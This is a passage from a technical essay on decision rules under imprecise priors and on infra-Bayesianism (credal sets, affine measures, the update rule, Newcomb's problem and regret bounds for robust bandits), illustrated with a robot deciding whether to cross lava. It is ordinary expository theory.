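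But the rule doesn't measure how much the disagreement matters. If the mean weight ranges from $-3.01$ to $10$, both routes survive, yet crossing can be worse by at most 0.01. A robot that asked the designer whenever more than one option survived would waste the designer's attention. Instead, the robot can use the surviving options to notice that the best choice is unsettled, and their largest regrets to decide whether it is worth asking.

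A designer who is available only before deployment can still help if the robot prepares several policies for her to choose from. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the uncertainty resolves after planning but before the agent acts. In all its benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced the largest regret more than any later addition did, often to nearly zero. Two policies are enough for the lava problem, since the designer can pick the shortcut or the safe route once she knows which she prefers. Finding the best policies is computationally hard, even when there is only one to find.

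The robot could instead keep to a default and depart from it only when every prior favours the change. If the default is the safe route, the robot crosses only when the lowest mean weight is above $-3$, as a maxmin robot does. If the default is the shortcut, the robot goes round only when the highest mean weight is below $-3$. The robot therefore follows the default whenever the priors disagree, and somebody has to choose that default.

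Or the robot could pick freely among the E-admissible routes. Each is best under some prior in the set, so a single free choice is no worse than the choice of a Bayesian with that prior. A series of free choices is riskier, because together they may not fit any one prior. Free choice also means that two identical robots may take different routes, one of them into the lava, and the designer could explain this only by saying that the rule allowed it.

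The main objection to these rules is that they fail when the robot most needs a decision. If it meets lava far from anyone it can ask, it has to do something, and waiting is another option whose value may be uncertain. The wider the set of priors, the less the rules exclude. If the set contains every prior, they exclude only the 9-step detour, which Wald's theorem had already ruled out without using priors. A defender can reply that it is better for the designer to choose a tie-breaking rule openly than to hide one in a prior. That is a fair point about transparency, but the robot still needs the tie-breaking rule because the set of priors doesn't determine which route to take.

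## How infra-Bayesianism works

With a set of priors over the value of lava, the robot in the running example is uncertain only about that value. It still knows how its wheels work, how long each route is and how every other terrain behaves. Infra-Bayesianism applies worst-case reasoning to agents that may be wrong about any of this, because none of their hypotheses describes the world exactly. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, and they presented it in 2020 in a series of online posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

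### When every hypothesis is false

Most guarantees about a Bayesian learner's performance assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses and has positive probability. Blackwell and Dubins proved that, under this assumption, the learner's predictions eventually match what happens, provided it keeps to the same policy. Cohen and Hutter's results about their pessimistic agent also assume realizability. Without realizability, the learner's predictions may never become accurate.

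Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of a learner watching a series of coin flips. The learner assumes the flips are independent and the coin has a fixed bias, and at first it considers every bias equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives the next head a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, none of the learner's hypotheses is true, but its estimate settles near one half, which is a tolerable approximation.

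Now suppose that the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the run of 16 heads, the learner has seen 21 heads in 31 flips and gives the next head a probability of two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails, and it takes 11 of them to bring the estimate down to one half. Returning to one half takes 21 flips in the next run and 43 in the one after that. The learner also grows more certain of the bias, and after about two million flips the standard deviation of its posterior is roughly 0.0003, yet its estimate keeps swinging between one third and two thirds.

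Adding doubling runs to the list would fix this case, but Kosoy argues that something will always be missing. In an interview with Filan (2021), she explained that an agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each hypothesis must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. The world contains the agent and may contain others just as complex. One agent may be able to model a weaker one exactly, but two agents usually can't both model each other exactly. A Bayesian agent is therefore certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute, which Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief".

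A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process that it cannot simulate. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and computes either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked or the size of the largest group in which no pair is linked. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either number for large networks. But the learner can find out which function it is by submitting ten points that are all linked to each other. The function will return 10 if it measures linked groups and 1 if it measures unlinked groups.

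According to the reply printed below Gelb's essay, the example holds but such cases are contrived, because no one could plausibly write down a list of hypotheses that a machine could feasibly learn from and that also contained an exact description of the universe. On this view, realizability fails for practical reasons rather than by logical necessity, but the practical claim is hard to dispute.

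### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis fixes some facts about the world and leaves the rest open. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is zero. Kosoy represents this hypothesis by the set of all probability distributions under which the even bits are certain to be zero. The set is closed and convex, so it is a credal set. The odd bits can form any sequence, including one that no computer could predict.

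Filan asked why the agent shouldn't average over the set. Kosoy answered that the average would be a single distribution, with definite predictions about the odd bits. The agent would also have to be able to compute it, which brings back the assumption that the world is simple.

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history of actions and observations. An environment and a policy together determine a probability distribution over complete histories. If a hypothesis specifies the environment only partly, the hypothesis and the policy determine a set of distributions. So a hypothesis is a map $\Lambda$ that assigns to each policy $\pi$ a credal set $\Lambda(\pi)$ of distributions over histories.

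Suppose the robot knows that each step lowers its reward by 1, but doesn't know whether lava will slow it down. Its hypothesis is that ordinary floor behaves as usual and that the lava cell may delay it by 0 to 20 steps. For the safe route, the map gives one distribution, under which the robot arrives after 8 steps. For the shortcut, it gives every distribution over arrival times from 5 to 25 steps.

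A list of possible environments would contain the same information, but with redundant detail. For example, suppose an agent can press a left or a right button, after which a light comes on or stays off. In one environment the light always comes on, and in another it never does. Adding a third environment, in which the light comes on only if the agent presses the left button, lengthens the list but doesn't change the map from policies to credal sets. Whichever button the agent presses, the third environment behaves exactly like one of the first two.

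The agent then applies the maxmin rule. If $f$ is the total reward of a history, and the agent has several hypotheses $\Lambda_i$ with prior weights $\zeta_i$, it chooses

$$\pi^\star\in\arg\max_\pi\ \sum_i \zeta_i \min_{p\in\Lambda_i(\pi)}E_p[f].$$

Infra-Bayesianism evaluates a policy by taking the worst-case expected reward within each hypothesis, then an ordinary average across hypotheses. If every credal set has only one member, the result is Bayesian expected reward. Kosoy and Appel picture the worst case as the choice of an adversary called Murphy, who sees the policy and then picks the worst distribution the hypothesis allows.

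Gelb illustrates the rule with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each is equally likely to have either answer. A predictor chooses which question to ask. The player can decline to answer, or can answer and win \$1.10 if right or lose \$1 if wrong. A Bayesian player who assumes that the predictor's choice has nothing to do with the answers expects to gain 5 cents by answering. But the predictor knows the answers and can foresee the player's replies, so it asks a question the player will get wrong whenever there is one. The player would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so answering loses 47.5 cents on average.

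An infra-Bayesian player can leave the predictor's choice unspecified. The worst case is a loss whatever answers the player plans to give, so it declines to play. A Bayesian who suspected a hostile predictor would decline too, but the infra-Bayesian doesn't have to guess how the predictor chooses.

However, a hypothesis that leaves too much open doesn't help an agent choose. Suppose a chess player's only hypothesis is that every position on the board will be legal. Being checkmated is legal, so the worst case is the same for every move. A useful hypothesis has to restrict the things that affect the agent's reward, and in a complicated world that may take a lot of detail. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the series that includes Gelb's essay, describes one way to reduce the detail needed. The agent groups many detailed states into a few coarse ones and uses a credal set for the transitions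 between them. It can then ignore the details and still have a guarantee about its performance in the full environment.

### Affine measures and infradistributions

Credal sets are enough for an agent that chooses a complete policy at the start and follows it. They cause problems when the agent updates and chooses again, as in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's urn examples. A maxmin agent often picks a plan because the plan does acceptably in every branch. Once the agent knows which branch it is in, prior-by-prior updating makes it ignore outcomes in the others, and the plan may no longer look best.

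Kosoy and Appel trace the problem to two pieces of information that this kind of updating discards. One is how strongly each distribution predicted the evidence. The other is how much reward the agent would have received, under each distribution, in the branches the evidence has ruled out. They keep both in an object called an affine measure, which is a pair

$$a=(\lambda\mu,\ b),\qquad a(f)=\lambda\,E_\mu[f]+b .$$

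Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda\ge 0$ is a scale factor that records the first piece of information, and $b\ge 0$ is a constant that records the second. An ordinary probability distribution has $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$. The theory assumes that total reward lies between 0 and 1. If rewards are bounded, this is only a choice of units.

An infradistribution $\Psi$ is a closed convex set of affine measures, and it values $f$ at

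$$\underline E_\Psi[f]=\min_{a\in\Psi}a(f).$$

The full definition has two further main requirements. First, the set must include every affine measure that would not lower this minimum for any $f$, so two sets that give every $f$ the same value are the same infradistribution. This also adds some measures with negative parts, which are there for mathematical reasons and don't change any values. Second, a reward of 0 in every history must have the value 0, and a reward of 1 in every history must have the value 1. A credal set is the special case in which all the affine measures that matter are ordinary probability distributions.

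Kosoy told Filan that she finds another description more elegant, in which both probability distributions and infradistributions are ways of computing expected values. The expected value of $f$ is linear in $f$ under a probability distribution but concave in $f$ under an infradistribution, because the minimum of several linear functions is concave. Concavity corresponds to the preference for hedging in Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

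The sets are infinite, but a program can often store them compactly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe the first working implementation, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The implementation stores only the corners of the set, because an average of affine measures is never worth less than the lowest-valued one.

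### Weighted and unweighted mixtures

An infra-Bayesian agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. A weighted mixture expresses ordinary uncertainty, for which the agent has probabilities. It takes one affine measure from each infradistribution and averages them with weights $w_i$, in every possible combination:

$$\sum_i w_i\Psi_i=\Big\{\sum_i w_i a_i : a_i\in\Psi_i\Big\}.$$

A policy's value under the mixture is the weighted average of its worst cases, as in the formula above for choosing a policy. An unweighted mixture, which Aryal and colleagues call a Knightian mixture, is the union of the infradistributions, and a policy's value under it is the lowest of its worst cases.

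Suppose the safe route is worth $-8$ and the robot has two hypotheses about the shortcut across the lava. The first is that lava behaves like ordinary floor, so the shortcut is worth $-5$. The second allows any delay of up to 100 steps, so the shortcut could be worth as little as $-105$. If the robot gives these hypotheses weights of 98 and 2 per cent, it values the shortcut at $-7$ and crosses. If it uses an unweighted mixture, it values the shortcut at $-105$ and takes the safe route.

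An agent can also combine the two operations. If a robot can't decide whether the second hypothesis has a probability of 2 or 4 per cent, it can form a weighted mixture for each figure and then take the union of the two. The shortcut is worth $-7$ under the first mixture and $-9$ under the second, so the robot goes round.

### The update rule

Suppose the agent observes an event $L$. Let $g$ be the reward the agent would have received in the histories that $L$ rules out, given its policy there. The update changes each affine measure as follows:

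$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \longmapsto\ \big(\lambda\,\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\,E_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

In this formula, $L$ equals 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others. The first part keeps only the histories that fit, without rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The second part adds the expected reward from the discarded histories to the constant.

In this example, an agent considers two distributions, $p$ and $q$. A signal arrives with probability 0.5 under $p$ and 0.9 under $q$. If it doesn't arrive, the agent receives a reward of 1. If it does, the agent chooses between option X, which gives a reward of 0 if $p$ is right and 1 if $q$ is right, and option Y, which gives 0.4 either way.

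Before the signal, a plan to choose X is worth $0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$ under $p$ and $0.1\times1+0.9\times1=1$ under $q$. A plan to choose Y is worth $0.5+0.5\times0.4=0.7$ under $p$ and $0.1+0.9\times0.4=0.46$ under $q$. The worst cases are 0.5 for X and 0.46 for Y, so the agent plans to choose X.

When the signal arrives, prior-by-prior updating gives X a worst case of 0 and Y one of 0.4, so the agent abandons its plan and chooses Y. The infra-Bayesian update turns $p$ into an affine measure with scale 0.5 and constant 0.5, and $q$ into one with scale 0.9 and constant 0.1. Each option then has the same value as before the signal.

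| After the signal | Under $p$ | Under $q$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, prior-by-prior | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y, prior-by-prior | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| X, infra-Bayesian | $0.5\times0+0.5=0.5$ | $0.9\times1+0.1=1$ | 0.5 |
| Y, infra-Bayesian | $0.5\times0.4+0.5=0.7$ | $0.9\times0.4+0.1=0.46$ | 0.46 |

The agent needs the constants as well as the scales. With the scales alone, X would be worth 0 under $p$ and 0.9 under $q$, and Y would be worth 0.2 under $p$ and 0.36 under $q$, so the agent would still switch to Y. Scaling alone also has the perverse effect of shrinking payoffs most under the distribution that gave the evidence the lowest probability, which makes that distribution more likely to be the worst case.

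Finally, the agent rescales the values so that a sure 0 is again worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1. After the signal, a sure 0 is worth 0.1 and a sure 1 is worth 1, so the agent subtracts 0.1 from every value and divides the result by 0.9. X is then worth 0.44 and Y 0.4. The ranking can't change, because the agent rescales every option in the same way.

With a single distribution, the update is Bayes' rule, because the constant adds the same amount to every option. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. Their infra-Bayesian agent, given a single affine measure, behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

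The agent also updates the weight on each hypothesis. It multiplies the weight by the difference between two values under that hypothesis: the value if the agent is certain to receive 1 after the observation, and the value if it is certain to receive 0. For a single distribution, this difference is the probability of the observation, as in Bayes' rule. In the example above, it is 0.9. If nothing the agent could still receive would change the worst case under a hypothesis, the difference is zero and the hypothesis's weight becomes zero.

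Oddly, the update depends on the agent's reward function and on what the agent would have done in other branches, as Kosoy pointed out to Filan. Suppose the agent receives 0 instead of 1 when the signal doesn't arrive. Both constants are then zero, and the agent chooses Y. Two agents can therefore see the same signal and face the same options but choose differently, because they would have received different rewards if the signal hadn't arrived.

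Because of the constants, the agent's ranking can also depend on the size of the stakes. In the original case, a third option that pays 0.5 for certain would be worth 0.55 after the signal, compared with 0.5 for X. Halving the payoffs of both options leaves X worth 0.5 but lowers the third option to 0.325, which reverses the ranking. A maxmin agent that satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms would never reverse its ranking this way. The infra-Bayesian agent satisfies those axioms when it ranks complete plans, but not when it ranks the rest of a plan after an observation.

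Someone who has seen the signal might ask why the constants should count. The 0.5 represents reward the agent will never receive, and of the two original options only Y now guarantees anything. Kosoy answers that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective and nothing forces a later self to respect an earlier one. Both rules specify how a later self should carry out the earlier self's plan, and she is interested in guarantees about the whole plan. The argument is persuasive for a designer who chooses a learning algorithm in advance, but less so for an agent that has no reason to care about its earlier plan.

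Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule in 1993, without using affine measures. Kosoy describes the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism as combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory.

### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds \$1,000. A reliable predictor has already put \$1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Players who take only the opaque box end up with more money, even though, once the boxes are filled, taking both always yields \$1,000 more than taking one.

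The standard model of an environment can't express this, because in it the world can respond to actions but not to the policy behind them. Kosoy and Appel instead leave the prediction unspecified and add a fictional rule that gives the player an infinite reward if their action contradicts the prediction. A player who takes one box then gets \$1 million if the prediction was right and an infinite reward if it was wrong, so the worst case is \$1 million. The worst case for a player who takes both boxes is \$1,000, so a player following the maxmin rule takes one box. The fictional rule never conflicts with experience, because the predictor is never wrong.

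Later work gives a more natural meaning to the infinite reward, which looks like a trick. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* lets the probabilities of the possible next states add up to less than one and interprets the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction, so a wrong prediction is impossible.

The method fails for some predictors. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the player to take just that box after seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the player to take both, it leaves the box empty, so the player can't prove it wrong or collect the infinite reward. The worst case for a player who would take one box is therefore an empty box. The method works only if outcomes don't depend on what the player would do in situations that have no chance of arising, a condition that Kosoy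 and Appel call pseudocausality. If the predictor sometimes fills the box at random, the player can see a full box, and the method works again.

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a version with \$1 in the transparent box, \$10 as the prize and an imperfect predictor. Taking one box is better when the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent chose accordingly. But the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. A planner that used the same model and picked the policy with the highest ordinary expected reward would have made the same choices.

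### Why the worst case?

Kosoy and Appel use the worst case mainly because it guarantees a minimum reward in every environment that fits the hypothesis, whatever happens in the parts of the world the hypothesis leaves open. An agent that assumed the best case would have no such guarantee. The guarantee is also the starting point for bounds on the regret of infra-Bayesian learners. Kosoy has also reported an unpublished theorem that, under mild conditions, searching for a policy with the strongest possible guarantee of almost any kind is equivalent to maximising a worst case over a suitable hypothesis.

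Applied to these affine measures, the maxmin rule gives minimax regret, for example, if the constant $b$ for each environment is a fixed large number $K$ minus the best reward attainable there. A policy's value in each environment is then $K$ minus its regret, so maximising its worst-case value minimises its largest regret. The hypothesis now depends on the reward function, unlike an ordinary description of the world.

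Newcomb's problem gives no reason to assume the worst case rather than the best. An agent that assumed the best case and treated wrong predictions as infinitely bad would also take one box.

The most common objection to infra-Bayesianism is that it is far too pessimistic. One critic imagined an agent that understands everything in a physics laboratory except one particle. If someone analyses data about the particle on a badly secured computer, the agent must treat it as possible that the data will make the computer do anything, including run a hostile superintelligence. The critic expected the agent to blow up the laboratory as a precaution.

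Kosoy told Filan that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one, not about everything it is unsure of. If the agent gives 5 per cent probability to a hypothesis under which anything could happen regardless of what it does, that hypothesis lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one the agent chooses.

The laboratory is a harder case, because destroying it would make a difference under the hostile hypothesis. Suppose that destroying it lowers reward by 0.1 if the computer is harmless, and raises the worst-case reward by 0.5 if the computer could do anything. If the agent gives the hostile hypothesis a weight of 1 per cent, the expected loss is 0.099 and the expected gain is 0.005, so it leaves the laboratory alone. It would destroy the laboratory only if that weight were above one sixth.

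The agent's pessimism also depends on which choices each hypothesis leaves to the adversary. Suppose an agent bets on coin flips and its hypothesis lets the adversary choose the coin's bias once, at the start. The agent can then learn the bias and do well whatever the adversary chose. If the adversary can change the bias before every flip, the agent can't learn anything about the next flip from past ones. Aryal and colleagues built a problem of this second kind with two slot-machine arms. At each step, the first arm's chance of paying out can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and the second's anything from 0.4 to 0.8. Their agent always pulls the second arm, however well the first has been paying. They defend this as correct because an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive to exploit the agent later, but it also means that the agent never benefits if the first arm really is better.

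Kosoy's reply is a good answer to the charge that infra-Bayesian agents must be paranoid. But the reply relies on the prior weights, and an agent that combined the two hypotheses about the laboratory in an unweighted mixture could well destroy the laboratory. So the designer has to decide which uncertainties should have weights and what those weights should be.

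## Infra-Bayesian learning guarantees and the unknown reward

An infra-Bayesian agent that still has to learn which hypothesis is true will usually earn less at first than it could guarantee itself if it already knew. Since 2024, Vanessa Kosoy and her co-authors have proved bounds on this shortfall. Their theorems assume that the agent knows its reward function, so they don't directly help a robot that doesn't know whether its designer wants it to avoid lava.

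### Regret against a partial hypothesis

Write $h(x)$ for the credal set of outcomes that a hypothesis $h$ allows when the agent takes action $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward when the outcome is $y$. The reward that the action guarantees, and the best guarantee available, are

$$v_h(x)=\min_{P\in h(x)}E_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)],\qquad V_h=\max_x v_h(x).$$

If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis, the infra-Bayesian regret over $T$ rounds is

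$$R_T=T\,V_{h^*}-E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

This compares the agent with a policy that knows $h^*$ but doesn't know what the adversary will choose within it.

Suppose the robot makes the same trip every day, and the only unknown is how long lava delays it. The true hypothesis allows any delay from 0 to 10 steps, and the actual delay is always 2. The shortcut guarantees only $-15$, while the safe route guarantees $-8$, so a robot that always takes the safe route has no infra-Bayesian regret. But the shortcut would have earned $-7$ each day, so over 100 days the robot earns 100 less than the best fixed action in hindsight.

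Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls this a "weaker notion of regret" and accepts it in exchange for assuming less about the world. Theorists usually compare a learner that faces an adversary with the best fixed action in hindsight, but that standard can be unattainable. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a family of problems in which regret measured this way must grow exponentially with the length of a task.

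The weaker standard is also more demanding than the example suggests, because several partial hypotheses can be true at once. If the delay is always 2 steps, the hypotheses "at most 10" and "at most 2" are both true, and the second guarantees $-7$. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis in its class does at least about as well as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis in that class. A robot with both hypotheses in its class must therefore learn to take the shortcut almost every day.

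### Robust bandits

Learning theorists call a repeated choice with no lasting state a bandit problem, after the slot machine, and call the options arms. Kosoy introduced a version with credal sets under the name imprecise bandits, since changed to robust bandits. The learner knows the class of hypotheses but not which one is true. In each round:

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks a distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis allows for that arm.
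3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution.
4. The learner receives a reward, which is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

The adversary can respond to everything that has happened so far, including the learner's latest choice.

Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from there to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The hypothesis fixes the average traffic on the third road and the average total number of leisure trips. It doesn't specify how residents divide those trips between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. An ordinary bandit model requires a fixed distribution of traffic for each setting of the lights. The standard model with an adversary requires the reward to vary smoothly with the setting, but drivers may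 change their habits abruptly when a red light becomes slightly too long.

With only a few arms, as with the robot's two routes, the learner doesn't need new methods. The arm with the best guarantee earns at least $V_{h^*}$ on average in every round, so an algorithm that nearly matches the best fixed arm in hindsight also has low infra-Bayesian regret. The learner needs new methods when there are very many arms, as with the traffic lights.

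Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence, selects the one with the highest guarantee, and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the outcomes narrow the set. The choice of hypothesis is optimistic, but the guarantee is a worst case over everything the hypothesis leaves open. Over $T$ rounds, the algorithm's regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many rounds double the total regret and halve the average per round. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$ in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require it. The constant factor grows with the number of unknown parameters and depends on the geometry of the credal sets.

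The bound applies to hypotheses that restrict average outcomes by equations, such as "the two kinds of trip add up to 0.6". Inequalities, such as "this arm's average reward is at least 0.6", can be much harder to learn. For one family of inequalities in $D$ dimensions, Kosoy shows that regret grows at least as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. The exponent is 0.8 in 11 dimensions and 0.9 in 21, where the average regret falls very slowly.

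### The cost of computation

The 2024 result shows how many rounds a learner needs, but not how much computing. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a case in which the computing time is manageable too. The arms $x$ and outcomes $y$ each lie in a ball, the reward is linear in both, and under every hypothesis the average outcome satisfies a set of linear equations, $Cy+Bx+d=0$. The set of solutions must also not be too close to tangent to the ball of outcomes.

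The simpler algorithm works in blocks of $n$ rounds and keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and average outcome it currently treats as possible.

1. If some arm has no outcome in the ellipsoid, the learner plays that arm for the whole block to find out about it.
2. Otherwise, it works out the worst reward for each arm over the outcomes in the ellipsoid, and plays the arm whose worst reward is highest.
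3. At the end of the block, it averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner at first ignores most of what the adversary could do. The learner doesn't have to find out about options the adversary never uses.

The regret calculation is short. Averaging $n$ noisy outcomes leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt n$. In a block that doesn't change the ellipsoid, the learner therefore loses at most about $1/\sqrt n$ per round, or $\sqrt n$ in total. A block that does change it can lose an amount proportional to $n$. But each change increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so only about $\log n$ such blocks can occur. With $T/n$ blocks, the total is about

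$$n\log n+\frac{T}{n}\sqrt n=n\log n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

Setting $n=T^{2/3}$ balances the two terms and gives regret of about $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, each block is 10,000 rounds long and the regret is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A better algorithm checks the average after every outcome and ends the block as soon as the discrepancy is large enough. This reduces the regret to about $\sqrt T$, or on the order of 1,000 for a million rounds. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from their notes. Both algorithms run in polynomial time, because choosing an arm reduces to a type of quadratic optimisation problem that is known to be efficiently solvable.

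Small changes to the set-up make the problem NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P equals NP. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. Others give the set of arms flat faces, or let the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters multiply one another in the equations. In each case, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which that step is easy but learning is still hard. The simplex result is the most discouraging of these because problems with a finite list of possible outcomes are so common.

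### Tasks with many steps

Appel and Kosoy extend the regret bounds to tasks that take many steps. The learner chooses a complete policy for each attempt, and the outcome is everything that happens during that attempt. In one of their examples, a household robot can predict fairly well its own movements and the objects it handles, but can describe the people around it only by a set of distributions. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they reduce the growth of regret from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$ over $T$ attempts, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

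Their general method estimates outcomes with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth, and the market's odds are the agent's current predictions. The algorithm sets the odds so that bets can redistribute wealth but never create it. If the odds conflict with a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor makes money on average. The bettor's wealth can't exceed the market's total, so the conflict can't last long.

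The market's predictions can agree with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. Suppose an arm's reward is 0.8 and a true hypothesis is that it is at least 0.7. If the market keeps predicting 0.9, its prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but always too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

### Where a prior remains

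The bettors' starting wealth is a prior over hypotheses. Suppose a true hypothesis starts with a share $\zeta$ of the wealth. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total error of the predictions relative to that hypothesis, measured by a squared distance between distributions, is at most

$$\ln\frac{1}{\zeta\delta}.$$

Appel and Kosoy state this for equal shares, but the argument about wealth works for any shares. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 5.3 for a hypothesis that starts with a tenth of the wealth and 16.8 for one that starts with a millionth. A badly chosen prior therefore slows this learner only moderately.

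The prior can matter much more for an agent that minimises its average regret over hypotheses. Let $\zeta_i$ be the prior weight of hypothesis $i$ and $R_i$ the agent's worst-case regret under it. If $\sum_i\zeta_iR_i\le\varepsilon$, it follows only that $R_i\le\varepsilon/\zeta_i$, so regret under a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million could be as high as a million times $\varepsilon$. Kosoy defends weighting hypotheses on the grounds that complicated ones are harder to learn, so an agent should expect more regret under them. One way to get the weights is to start with a prior that favours simple, exact descriptions of the world, then replace each description with a partial hypothesis that a computer can handle.

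A badly weighted prior can also mislead an agent. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that receives messages in Morse code through its observations. The messages say it will get a long run of rewards if, until a certain date, it keeps taking an action that lowers its reward. When the date passes and no reward arrives, a new message gives a later date. If the agent's prior gives substantial weight to hypotheses in which such promises come true, and very little to any other explanation of the messages, the agent keeps taking the action. This happens to both infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents. The prior in the example is contrived, and one that favours simple hypotheses might avoid the problem, but it might do so for both kinds of agent.

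The choice of hypothesis class also matters, because an agent can behave foolishly and still have low regret under every hypothesis in a narrow class. Suppose that an agent loses 3 units of reward for each bad observation and 1 for each pointless action. It takes the pointless action every round while good and bad observations alternate, and stops for good once the pattern breaks. Every hypothesis in its class specifies a fixed range for the chance of a bad observation. An adversary that can keep the pattern going, for an average loss of 2.5 per round, can also make every observation bad, for a loss of 3. The pointless action therefore adds almost nothing to the agent's worst-case regret, but if observations in the real world alternate, the agent needlessly loses 1 unit every round.

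Adding the hypothesis "every second observation is good" exposes the mistake. Under that hypothesis, a sensible agent loses at most 1.5 per round on average, while the foolish one can lose 2.5. Partial hypotheses have an advantage here because a rough description of the pattern can be enough. The same essay considers a world where the bad observations come at the square-free positions, those not divisible by any square above 1, such as 4 or 9. About 61 per cent of positions are square-free. A hypothesis specifying only that every fourth and every ninth observation is good leaves 67 per cent of positions open. An adversary bound by this hypothesis would do better to copy the square-free pattern and exploit the habit than to make all the open observations bad. An agent with low regret under the hypothesis therefore can't have the habit.

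The essay concludes that the guarantees are still fairly weak, because it isn't clear how broad the class must be to cover the environments an agent might meet. It also questions how badly Bayesian agents do by comparison. In a second interview with Filan (2022), Kosoy said that a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all wrong about the odd-numbered bits of a sequence can fail to learn a simple rule about the even-numbered ones. This is true of some priors, but Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a predictor using Solomonoff's prior, which covers all computable sequences and favours simple ones, does learn that every even-numbered bit is 1, whatever the odd-numbered bits are. The essay leaves open whether this is also true when the even-numbered bits are random with fixed odds.

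### A reward function the agent already knows

In all these theorems, the agent can calculate its reward from what it observes. The robot may be unsure how long lava will delay it, but it knows that each step costs 1. If lava causes no delay, it learns to take the shortcut every day and has no regret by the designed reward, even if the designer dreads lava. (Unobservable rewards raise further problems for any learner with a set of priors.)

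The online discussion *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning?* considers treating people's unknown utility function as part of the environment, so that the agent assumes the worst utility function its evidence allows. The questioner worried that such an agent might see no point in learning what people want, since it would expect the answer to be bad whatever it did.

Whether the robot asks the designer about the lava weight depends on whether the uncertainty is within one hypothesis or between hypotheses. Suppose the weight is either $-10$ or $10$, and asking reduces the total reward by 1. If a single hypothesis allows both weights, the robot, like a plain maxmin robot, doesn't ask. If each weight is instead a separate hypothesis with a prior probability of one half, asking yields $-9$ when the weight is $-10$ and $4$ when it is $10$, an average of $-2.5$. The safe route yields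 $-8$ and crossing without asking yields $-5$ on average, so the robot asks. It would do so for any probability of the favourable weight between about 8 and 86 per cent.

The case for asking is stronger over many trips. If the designer likes lava, a robot that never crosses it gets 13 less on every trip than it could guarantee by crossing. To keep its regret low under that hypothesis, the robot has to find out whether she likes lava, and one question is enough. So an infra-Bayesian agent can have good reason to learn about values, provided its hypotheses treat the possible values separately and its observations include the designer's answers. Neither condition helps with lava if the designer isn't there to answer. On a single trip, the robot's behaviour depends on ordinary prior weights over what she wants.

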